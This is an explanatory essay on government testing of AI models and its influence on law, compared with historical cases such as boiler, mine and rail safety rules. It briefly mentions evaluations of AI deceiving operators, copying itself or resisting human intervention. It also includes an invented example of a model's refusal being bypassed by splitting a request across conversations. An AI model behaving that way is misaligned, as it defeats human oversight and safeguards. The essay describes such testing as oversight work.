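# Government testing of AI models and its effect on law

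## What it means for testing to shape law

State model evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour by or on behalf of a government body. It became an established government activity in November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a testing institute. Ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Most of these bodies cannot make or enforce rules. They can affect the law only if ministers, legislators or officials learn of their results and choose to act.

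Governments justified the new bodies partly by what may be called the learn-then-regulate argument, that a state should first study a technology, through testing among other means, and legislate only once it knows what the dangers are. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, says that the first step is to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and that "this will then inform our regulatory framework".

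### What governments test, and how

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by the many purposes it can serve. This range of purposes makes testing hard, because nobody has a full list of what people will do with a model that can draft a letter, write a computer program and explain how a virus spreads.

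Testers therefore combine several methods. In a task-based test, they give the model a batch of problems, such as breaking into a practice computer network, run each problem many times and count the successes. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as biology or computer security question the model at length and try to get something dangerous out of it. In safeguard tests, testers attack the defences around the model, such as its trained refusals and the filters that screen questions and answers, and record how much effort it takes to get through. The UK government expected this work to range from attacks on whole systems to close examination of single components.

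The same founding paper listed four subjects for early evaluations: misuse, for instance in cybercrime or weapons acquisition; harm to society, such as privacy violations and biased outputs; the strength of safeguards; and "loss of control", meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

Test results have limits as a basis for law. Testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may not have tried the right approach. The UK government acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system, and for that reason it ruled out declaring any system "safe". Outsiders also get limited information about the tests. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, reported that the institute would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

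### The British and American institutes

The British body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, which means examining models before their developers release them.

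AISI tests models by invitation. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the same position and added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. In September of that year, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal means of insisting on access, which resumed after 17 days.

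Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The task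 that concerns law directly is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun to ask why. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Moving them closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI could give test results more influence on policy, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it does if CAISI doesn't publish its research.

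A state body that tests products may or may not also have the power to regulate them. ABC News compared AI testing with American car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards itself. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

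### Whom a rule binds

In everyday speech, "regulation" can mean anything from an act of parliament to a company's promise. When asking whether tests changed the law, the useful distinction between these is who has to obey each one.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Whomever the text covers: companies, individuals, public bodies |
| Regulation | A ministry or agency, using a power that a statute grants | Whomever the statute lets it regulate |
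| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies mostly feel it indirectly, for instance as suppliers |
| Procurement ban | A legislature or an executive | Government buyers and often their contractors; other customers may still buy the product |
| Guidance | An agency | Nobody, unless a binding rule adopts it |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Usually nobody in law |

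(An EU "regulation" is a law that the Union's legislature passes, so it belongs in the first row.)

These differences have practical effects. After President Trump ordered the change from "AI" to "super intelligence", NASA staff came under pressure to alter the agency's communications and digital systems, as Dinner reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). A private company could go on writing "AI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft that the agency opened to public comment. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The draft is guidance that developers may ignore. The safety pact of September 2026, in which Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", is also voluntary. Only the first four rows of the table contain binding rules.

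### Laws about testing

Some binding rules about testing are easily mistaken for rules that testing produced. An act that creates an evaluation body or raises its budget is evidence that legislators wanted tests, but it may precede the first result by years. A statute that requires developers to test their models can likewise rest on a general belief that testing is prudent. Such a law could also follow from a finding. For example, an institute might discover that companies overlook serious flaws in their own models, and a parliament might respond by making outside tests compulsory. But establishing that link requires more evidence than the word "evaluation" in a statute.

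An evaluation-based trigger, a legal provision whose scope or duties depend on a test result, goes further. For example, a rule might require stronger security for any model that scores above a certain mark on a virology exam. Under such a rule, every future result has legal consequences, though past results may not have influenced the rule, since its drafters may have guessed at the mark.

### Direct, conceptual and symbolic use

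Scholars of public policy have asked for half a century what happens to the research that governments pay for. The classic paper on the question, Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), set out seven ways of understanding the use of research, which later writers commonly reduce to three.

Direct use, which the literature often calls instrumental, means that a finding changes a specific decision or the wording of a rule. It corresponds to what Weiss called the problem-solving model, in which officials facing a choice get a missing piece of information from research. She considered high hopes for this model "wildly optimistic". AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which quotes the paper, reproduces her list of the conditions that must coincide. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that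 depends at least partly on information. Somebody must have worked out which information is missing. The research must fit the terms of the choice, give a clear and well-supported answer, and arrive while the decision-makers are still deciding. They must also understand it, and it must not offend strong political interests. Weiss observed that when studies did affect decisions directly, the decisions were usually minor and narrow.

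Weiss was writing about social science, and a count of successful break-ins to a practice network may be harder to dispute than a study of schooling. But most of her conditions concern the decision-makers and the timing of their decisions, so even a flawless evaluation can fail to meet them, for example by appearing in a year when no bill is before the legislature.

Conceptual use means that findings change how lawmakers understand a problem without settling any particular decision. Weiss called this enlightenment, a process in which ideas from research spread through the informed public until they shape what people think the problem is. A legislator who has seen several evaluation reports might come to think of AI mainly as a hacking risk, and vote accordingly on a bill that mentions none of the reports. Conaway, recommending an earlier Weiss article on the subject, judged conceptual use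 far more common than direct use. Davies and Nutley, in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (2015), criticised scholars for focusing on direct use at the expense of conceptual use. Weiss herself had reservations about enlightenment, because false generalisations can spread in the same way as true ones and sensational studies crowd out important ones.

Symbolic use means citing a finding in support of a decision already taken. It covers two more of Weiss's models. In the political model, people who have already chosen a side use research to argue for it. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency may deflect criticism by pointing out that it is doing research. A government that answers every call for an AI law by mentioning its testing institute would be using the institute tactically, whatever the tests had found.

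### Four checks

Four questions help to judge a claim that a test result shaped a law. Did the result come before the law was drafted? Does the legislative record cite the result? Does the law's content depend on it? Would another cause have produced the law anyway?

The reasoning behind them comes from process tracing, a method for working out why a particular event happened by looking for telling pieces of evidence within the case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence into four tests, following categories that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera published in 1997. The sorting depends on whether passing the test is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, and whether it is sufficient. A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient: a hypothesis that fails is out, and one that passes merely stays in. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver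 Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon. That kept him under suspicion and proved nothing. (The horse did it.)

Timing is a hoop test for direct use. If the wording of a rule existed before anyone involved knew of the finding, the finding did not produce the wording. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because many other things precede any law, among them elections, scandals, lobbying campaigns and other countries' statutes. A committee may add a clause months after a bill's introduction, so the relevant date is that of the clause. Officials may also see a result long before the public does. When it is unclear who knew what and when, the test can no longer rule out direct use and becomes what Collier calls a straw in the wind, a clue that shifts the odds slightly. Failing the test does not rule out symbolic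 use, which requires a finding that arrives after the decision.

Citation is a "straw in the wind", weak evidence either way, because ministers quote reports that had no influence on them and drafters borrow from reports that they never mention. A law's content can be stronger evidence. If a clause prohibits a weakness that only one government test had described, that comes close to Collier's "smoking gun", a clue that confirms a hypothesis when present but does not refute it when absent. A test may have influenced a law that contains no such clause, since an alarming result can also push a government into passing a law in general terms. Rival causes are usually the hardest to judge, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the test. Testing and another cause can also both contribute, as when a scandal supplies the votes for a law and a test report supplies its wording.

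All four checks are best at detecting direct use. Conceptual use may leave no citation or distinctive clause, so a researcher who relies on these checks will tend to undercount it.

An invented case shows how the checks work. In January a government introduces a bill that requires AI developers to maintain "reasonable safeguards". In February criminals shut down a city's water supply without help from AI, and the attack gets heavy news coverage. In March the national testing institute reports that a leading model refuses to explain how to sabotage water pumps, but gives the instructions when the user splits the request over several conversations. In May a committee adds clause 7, which requires developers to test their safeguards against split requests. The bill passes in October, after a speech in which the minister praises the institute's report.

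The general duty fails on timing because its text predates the report by two months, so the minister's praise is symbolic use with respect to that duty. Clause 7 passes on timing. If the committee's minutes also cite the report, that is weak evidence that the report shaped the clause. The clause's content is stronger evidence, since the clause would have had little point if the model had withstood split requests. The attack on the water supply may well explain why the bill passed, but it involved no AI and cannot explain a clause about split requests. A more serious rival cause would be a university team that had published the same weakness a year earlier. If the committee never heard from such a team and copied its description of the test from the institute's report, then clause 7 is a case of direct use, though it is only one clause in a law that the government had already decided to propose.

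## 1830 to 1990: Boilers, coal mines and acid rain

The argument for learning first and regulating later is much older than AI. In 1830 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, concluded that regulation of steamboats was overdue, but that no law would pass until someone found out why their boilers exploded. The US government paid for the experiments, and in the twentieth century it paid for long studies of coal mine accidents and acid rain. Congress eventually passed binding rules on all three subjects. Some clauses in those laws came directly from the research, while others ignored or even contradicted it.

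### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about sixty. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute had begun its own inquiry, and he offered the institute money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, according to *The Future Of An Explosion*, an article in *Invention & Technology*. Historians usually count this funding as the first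 federal grant for scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836 Bache and his colleagues tested several popular explanations for boiler explosions. They built two small boilers, one of them a glass cylinder fourteen inches long, so that they could watch the water. They found that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, so it could not produce the hydrogen that some engineers blamed for explosions. In a quarry outside Philadelphia they fed steam into a boiler gradually until it burst, which showed that an explosion did not require the sudden surge of pressure that others blamed. When they pumped water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. Many had thought the water would flash into vapour and tear the boiler apart. John G. Burke describes these results in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*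 (1966), the standard history, which Langlois and colleagues quote.

The team also found that gauge cocks, the small taps on the side of the boiler that engineers used to judge the water level, gave misleading readings, and that boiler metal weakened when the fire repeatedly heated it without water covering it. French law required boilers to carry plugs of a soft alloy that would melt at a set temperature and let the steam out. The experimenters discovered that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, so it no longer melted when it should. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube that would let heat through but protect it from the pressure. Meanwhile Walter Johnson, a chemist, measured the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures.

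The Franklin Institute published its first report in 1836, and Congress received the findings that year with the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury*. The report on metals followed in 1837. The Institute recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress showed little interest. President Martin Van Buren urged it to act, and in January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat bill, but the House did not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 120 to 151 people, depending on the count. The House then acted, and the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers became law on 7 July.

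The act required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected every six months. District judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. Inspectors had to make "a thorough examination", but the act did not specify a test or a standard of strength. Negligent crew members faced up to ten years' hard labour if passengers died, and in a lawsuit an explosion was sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

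Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, writes that Congress used the Institute's results to frame this act, and Langlois and colleagues also think the study influenced it. The act's wording offers little evidence for that. It includes inspection and penalties, which were on the Institute's list, but a House bill had already proposed federal inspections in 1832, four years before the Institute reported. The act almost entirely omits the minimum technical standards, which depended most on the experiments.

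One clause of the act may have made boats more dangerous. It ordered captains to open the safety valve at every stop or face a $200 fine. Steamboats usually kept their fires burning at landings, but the main engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too and the water level sank. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce objected that an open valve drained the boiler faster, so unless the pump kept working, the rule "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent". Bache had published a similar warning in 1831 that opening the valve by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion". Part of his reasoning rested on the flash theory, which his team later disproved, but the committee's point about draining the boiler did not depend on that theory.

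The same committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board. It noted that only a hydrostatic test, which means filling the boiler with water under high pressure, would reveal hidden defects. The 1838 act did not require this test, so inspectors seldom if ever did it. The committee drew its remedies largely from a British inquiry of 1839 and from French law. It had not absorbed the Institute's results, since it blamed many explosions partly on water that foamed up into overheated steam and instantly turned to steam.

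One reason may be that hardly anyone had read the report. Apart from instalments in the Institute's journal, only 500 copies existed, and most of the men who ran the river boats did not know of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report on explosions, with long extracts from the Institute's study. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, lists other obstacles to a better law: opposition from owners and disagreement about the causes of explosions. The most serious obstacle, according to the paper, was doubt about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere with private property, a question that no boiler experiment could settle.

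Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The U.S. Congress passed the act on 30 August 1852, and it was far more exact than the first. It set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler of standard size and required a yearly test at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required licences for engineers and pilots, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local inspectors. Several of its technical clauses correspond to work the Institute had done, though most of these also have another possible source.

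| Clause of the 1852 act | Related work by the Institute | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hydrostatic test | General call for inspections | French practice, which a Philadelphia city committee had recommended by 1824 |
| Water gauge in addition to gauge cocks | Finding that gauge cocks mislead | Better glass, which made tube gauges practical around 1850 |
| Water supply that works while the boat is stopped | Finding that uncovered metal weakens | A bill of 1832 |
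| Plugs of alloy that melt when overheated | Finding that pressure spoils the alloy | French rules of 1823 |
| Iron plates stamped with their quality | Johnson's tests of metals | Senate committee's remarks on hidden differences in iron, 1840 |

All of these clauses pass the timing check, and together they make direct use likely, though few of them individually pass the check for rival causes. The alloy clause has the best-documented link to the laboratory. Bernhardt traces how Bache's idea of protecting the alloy in a tube led to a patented alarm, the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury treated as the way to comply with the law. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. It apparently did not work well. Steamboat engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of the machinery to it, and by the early 1860s it had disappeared.

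The 1852 act as a whole did much better. Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance that people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 they expected from the earlier trend. In 1860 the rate was still 2.2, but the expected rate had fallen to 3.7. They detected no effect from the 1838 act. They attribute most of the drop after 1852 to the hydrostatic test, to which the Institute had contributed less than it had to the alloy.

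Their main argument, however, is that the research was worthwhile. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, well before any federal law, as builders improved their boilers. The economists suggest that paying for research and spreading the results may have saved more lives than regulation did. This is reasonable but hard to test. The river men could not have learned much from a report they had not seen, and when the economists looked for a break in the figures around 1850, just after the large reprint, they found none that was statistically significant. Such a test would miss a gradual effect, which would look like part of the general trend.

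### Coal mines

Accidents killed 3,242 American coal miners in 1907, the worst year on record. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 of them. In November 1909 a mine fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 more. In May 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to investigate how such accidents happened and how to prevent them. The statute expressly denied the Bureau's staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines, work the states regarded as their own.

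The Bureau's most important early work concerned coal dust. Many mine operators believed that a large explosion needed methane, the natural gas that seeps out of coal seams. Researchers at the US Geological Survey had begun to test the idea before 1910, and the Bureau took over their programme. In October 1911 the Bureau set off a dust explosion in an experimental mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, in front of an audience from the industry. Its engineers then spent years working out how to stop such explosions. They recommended rock-dusting, in which miners spread powdered limestone through the tunnels. A blast throws the limestone into the air with the coal dust, and the limestone absorbs enough heat to put out the flame.

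Companies could ignore this advice unless a state made it law. Utah did so after an explosion at Castle Gate killed 172 miners in 1924, but the federal government had no such power. It had no general right to enter a mine until May 1941, after explosions in 1940 had killed 91 men at Bartley, West Virginia, 72 at Willow Grove, Ohio, and 63 at Sonman, Pennsylvania. The 1941 act let federal inspectors enter mines, examine conditions and publish what they found, but it did not let them order changes.

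The Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois shows how little that could achieve. Federal inspectors visited it repeatedly from 1942 and reported dangerous accumulations of coal dust, and the state's inspector gave similar warnings. On 25 March 1947 the dust exploded and killed 111 men. Congress responded by authorising a federal safety code but provided no means of enforcing it.

Enforcement of the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act began in July 1952, seven months after an explosion killed 119 people at West Frankfort, Illinois. The act let inspectors order miners out of a mine if they were in imminent danger, but it exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers and set no fines for ordinary breaches of its safety rules. It focused on accidents that killed several people at once, though most miners who died in accidents died alone or with one or two others.

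On 20 November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and television crews reported from the site. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act followed on 30 December 1969. It required at least four inspections a year in every underground coal mine, fines for all violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones.

A disaster explains the date of each of these statutes better than any research finding does. The Bureau had known about coal dust for 30 years when inspectors gained the right to enter mines, and it learned nothing decisive in 1941, 1952 or 1969. The United Mine Workers, the miners' union, had also been campaigning for federal enforcement. But the disasters do not explain the technical content of the rules. The 1969 act required dust in most parts of a mine to contain at least 65 per cent incombustible material. That figure came from the Bureau's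 explosion tests and its measurements, in the 1920s, of how fine the dust in American mines was, not from the wreckage at Farmington. This is a very clear case of direct use.

It also shows that a finding written into a statute can become outdated. Later mining machines produced finer dust, which explodes more easily, so 65 per cent was no longer enough. The government raised the figure to 80 per cent in 2010, after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men.

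The 1969 act also allowed only "permissible" explosives in underground coal mines and required permissible electrical equipment at the coal face. Permissible products were those that had passed the government's tests and met its specifications. The Bureau had tested explosives and published lists of permissible ones since its early years, as advice. Once Congress adopted the category, what a mine could lawfully use depended on test results, which makes this an early evaluation-based trigger.

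The act's limit on the dust that miners breathe, meant to prevent black lung disease, relied mainly on British studies of miners' exposure. The Bureau had concentrated on accidents and paid much less attention to diseases that develop slowly. Black lung became a national issue only when West Virginia miners went on strike in early 1969.

The Bureau's defenders can point out that its advice saved lives while Congress hesitated. Annual deaths in coal mine accidents fell from 3,242 in 1907 to 1,266 in 1941 and 548 in 1952, all before strong federal enforcement. By then many companies had adopted rock-dusting and safer explosives, and the Bureau had trained large numbers of miners in first aid and rescue. But the number of miners also fell and state laws improved, so the Bureau can claim credit for only part of the decline. Its advice also failed to prevent the disaster at Centralia, where the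 mine's owner had received it for years.

### Acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. By the late 1970s many scientists, and the Canadian government, blamed American coal-burning power stations for killing fish in lakes on both sides of the border. In June 1980 Congress passed the Acid Precipitation Act, which ordered a ten-year study but did not limit emissions. The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) cost between $500 million and $600 million by most accounts.

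NAPAP's surveys of regions with sensitive waters identified about 1,180 acidic lakes and 4,670 acidic streams. Acid from the air was the main cause in 75 per cent of the lakes and 47 per cent of the streams. Drainage from mines and natural acids from decaying plants accounted for most of the others. The researchers found no general decline of American forests due to acid rain, although it was harming red spruce high in the northern Appalachians. They could not detect damage to crops at normal levels of acidity. Sulphur pollution also made the air hazy and corroded stone and metal.

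The findings were in dispute before the study ended. NAPAP's interim assessment of September 1987 said that relatively few lakes had become acidic, but it counted only those with a pH below 5, and some fish and other animals suffer in much less acidic water. Many scientists and the Canadian government objected to the summary, and the programme's director, Lawrence Kulp, resigned soon afterwards. During these years the Reagan administration also cited the need for more research as a reason to oppose controls, which is the tactical use of research that Weiss described.

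The deadlock ended for political reasons. George H. W. Bush had promised action on acid rain in his 1988 presidential campaign. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who had long advocated controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. In June 1989 Bush proposed cutting annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, and on 15 November 1990 he signed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which set that target. NAPAP released its main scientific reports and a draft of its final assessment during 1990, while Congress was already working on the bill, and published the final version in 1991.

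Mitchell had proposed a 10-million-ton cut in 1981, when NAPAP had barely started, so the target predates NAPAP's findings. Emissions trading, under which power stations could buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide, came mainly from economists and the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. The scientific case for letting companies choose where to make the cuts also had a source outside NAPAP. A National Research Council panel had concluded in 1983 that, over eastern North America as a whole, acid deposition would fall roughly in proportion to emissions.

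Yet the statute mentions one part of NAPAP's work by name. The amendments define a power station's "actual 1985 emission rate" as the rate in the NAPAP emissions inventory, and the number of permits that some power stations receive depends on it. This use of the inventory passes the checks for timing, citation and content, and no rival cause can account for it, since without it Congress would have had to find another set of figures. Congress therefore used the programme's emissions data directly, while the programme's research on lakes and forests had at most a conceptual influence.

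Opinions differ on how large that influence was. In its April 1991 report, NAPAP's own Oversight Review Board, led by the economist Milton Russell, expressed respect for much of the science but said that the programme had neglected assessment, the work of combining results to answer decision-makers' questions. It advised later programmes to start from those questions. Edward Rubin, Lester Lave and Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University were harsher, arguing that NAPAP's science was good but came too late and was of little use for policy. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the programme, complained that Congress had ignored evidence that the damage was limited.

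Participants have replied that the research's influence should not be judged by the final report, because congressional staff and officials heard about results in briefings, hearings and drafts throughout the 1980s. This is plausible, and the four checks tend to miss this kind of influence. The research may have assured legislators that the problem was real and that a gradual reduction would be enough, since it found no sign that the forests were about to collapse. But it is difficult to name a provision on the size or timing of the cuts that would have been different without the research.

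Events after 1990 provide a stronger defence of the programme. Emissions trading needed reliable figures for each power station, which NAPAP had helped to assemble. NAPAP's monitoring also gave scientists a baseline for measuring recovery. Emissions fell at a lower cost than most forecasts had predicted. Later economic studies suggest that the cuts were worth making, mostly because they prevented deaths from breathing fine sulphate particles, a subject that had received only a small part of the programme's attention over ten years of study.

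### How long the findings waited

The delays below run from the first major finding on a subject to a federal rule that bound companies.

| Subject | First finding | Binding rule | Years | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers: inspection and penalties | 1836 | 1838 | 2 | *Moselle* explosion, at least 120 dead |
| Boilers: technical standards | 1836 | 1852 | 16 | Seven explosions, more than 700 dead |
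| Coal dust: right of entry for inspectors | 1911 | 1941 | 30 | Three explosions in 1940, 226 dead |
| Coal dust: limited enforcement | 1911 | 1952 | 41 | West Frankfort explosion, 119 dead |
| Coal dust: fines for all violations | 1911 | 1969 | 58 | Farmington explosion, 78 dead |
| Acid rain: cuts in sulphur dioxide | 1987 | 1990 | 3 | New president and new Senate leader |

The shortest delays between research and law make Congress look more responsive to the research than it was. Congress acted two years after the Institute's boiler report, but left out most of its technical content. The three-year delay for acid rain is counted from an interim assessment whose summary played down the problem. The delay is ten years if counted from the act that commissioned the study, and NAPAP's final assessment came out a year after the law passed. Power stations did not have to make the first cuts in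 emissions until 1995.

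## 1969 to 2022: Rail safety, Huawei equipment and face recognition

The Bureau of Mines slowly gained powers over the industry it studied, but three more recent bodies could only report what they found. They are the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain, and the face recognition testing programme at NIST, the agency that now also houses CAISI. This limit makes them more like today's AI institutes than the Bureau is. Binding rules followed in all three fields. The NTSB's findings explain most of what the American rail rule required. US trade sanctions did more than the Huawei centre's reports to bring about the British ban. A Virginia law on police use of face recognition, which lasted four years, used NIST's test scores.

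### Automatic braking on American railways

In August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing 4 people and injuring 43. Congress had created the NTSB two years earlier to find the causes of transport accidents. According to METRO Magazine, the board made its first recommendation about automatic train control after investigating the collision. The power to order railways to install equipment belonged to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), not the board.

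Engineers now call the technology positive train control. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives speed limits and signal instructions by radio, and constantly recalculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is about to pass a red signal or enter a curve too fast, the computer warns the driver. If the driver does not react, the computer applies the brakes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put positive train control on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there. The board also kept finding accidents that the system would have prevented. It counted 154, the last of them in 2019 (NTSB, 2021), and its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) put the death toll at almost 300. From 1994, Congress provided about $40 million for prototypes in Illinois, in Alaska and on the eastern railroads, according to a report the Congressional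 Research Service (2008) published shortly before the law passed.

The FRA objected to the cost. In 1997 it consulted an advisory committee, which estimated that equipping the largest railroads with train control would cost between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years, depending on the system's sophistication. The accidents avoided would save only about $500 million to $850 million. In 2005 the FRA set a performance standard for railroads that chose to install the technology, but did not require any to install it. It accepted that train control had benefits besides safety, whose value was disputed, but concluded that direct safety benefits alone could not justify a mandate under "normal cost/benefit principles". The NTSB could do little to overcome this objection by investigating more accidents, since each one changed the totals only slightly.

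Congress could weigh the costs differently. Freight train collisions at Macdona, Texas, in 2004 and Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005 released chlorine gas and killed a total of 12 people. In 2007 James Oberstar, the new chairman of the House transportation committee, introduced a rail safety bill, and the House passed it in October by 377 votes to 38. The bill required the largest railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2014. The Bush administration opposed the mandate. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 1 August 2008, with a deadline at the end of 2018.

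On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102. The House approved a compromise bill on 24 September, the Senate passed it a week later, and President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October.

Both houses of Congress had already voted for a mandate before the Chatsworth collision, though accounts of the law tend to emphasize the collision. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), for example, traces the mandate to a series of accidents and singles out Chatsworth. The collision probably sped up the compromise between the two houses, and it may have tightened the deadline, which the final act set at the end of 2015, much nearer to the House's date than to the Senate's. Without the collision, the bill might even have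 failed, because Congress was near the end of its session and in the middle of a banking crisis. Given the size of the majorities, though, Congress would probably have taken up the mandate again the next year.

The act made direct use of the NTSB's findings. The board had first made its recommendation 38 years earlier, so the timing is consistent with its influence. The Congressional Research Service's briefing cites the board's accident reports and its list, which is weak evidence on its own, but the act's content is stronger evidence. It covers main lines that carry passengers and those that carry gases poisonous to inhale, the two kinds of traffic in the worst recent accidents. It also defines positive train control as a system that prevents collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.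 The briefing had described only the first three functions. The fourth addresses the cause of the Graniteville accident. The FRA's advisory committee had also worked on definitions, so the board was not the only possible source, but no other official body had pressed for the requirement for so long.

Installation took another 12 years and cost the railroads billions of dollars. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, and for some railroads to 2020. They finished in December 2020, 51 years after Darien.

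The NTSB's overall record looks much better than this. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. The board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. In 2025 it closed 67 after an acceptable response and 9 after an unacceptable one.

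Many of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendations that were accepted did not change the law, because the board also addresses recommendations to manufacturers, transport companies and unions. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board, because a small lock ring was missing from a part that controlled the tail. The manufacturer improved its maintenance instructions at the board's request, and the board closed the matter in April 2026. The acceptance rate includes changes like this one, so it is a poor guide to how often findings become binding rules. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which would have to write most rules for railways, has been much harder to persuade. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) relays a journalism centre's finding that the agency had acted on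 only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations.

### Huawei equipment in British networks

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, began supplying BT, Britain's largest telecoms operator, in the mid-2000s. Some officials feared that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy on Britain or disable its networks. A centre for evaluating Huawei's equipment opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010, after BT and others raised concerns, according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the centre answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Commsrisk, a website about risks in telecoms, called this an "unusual arrangement".

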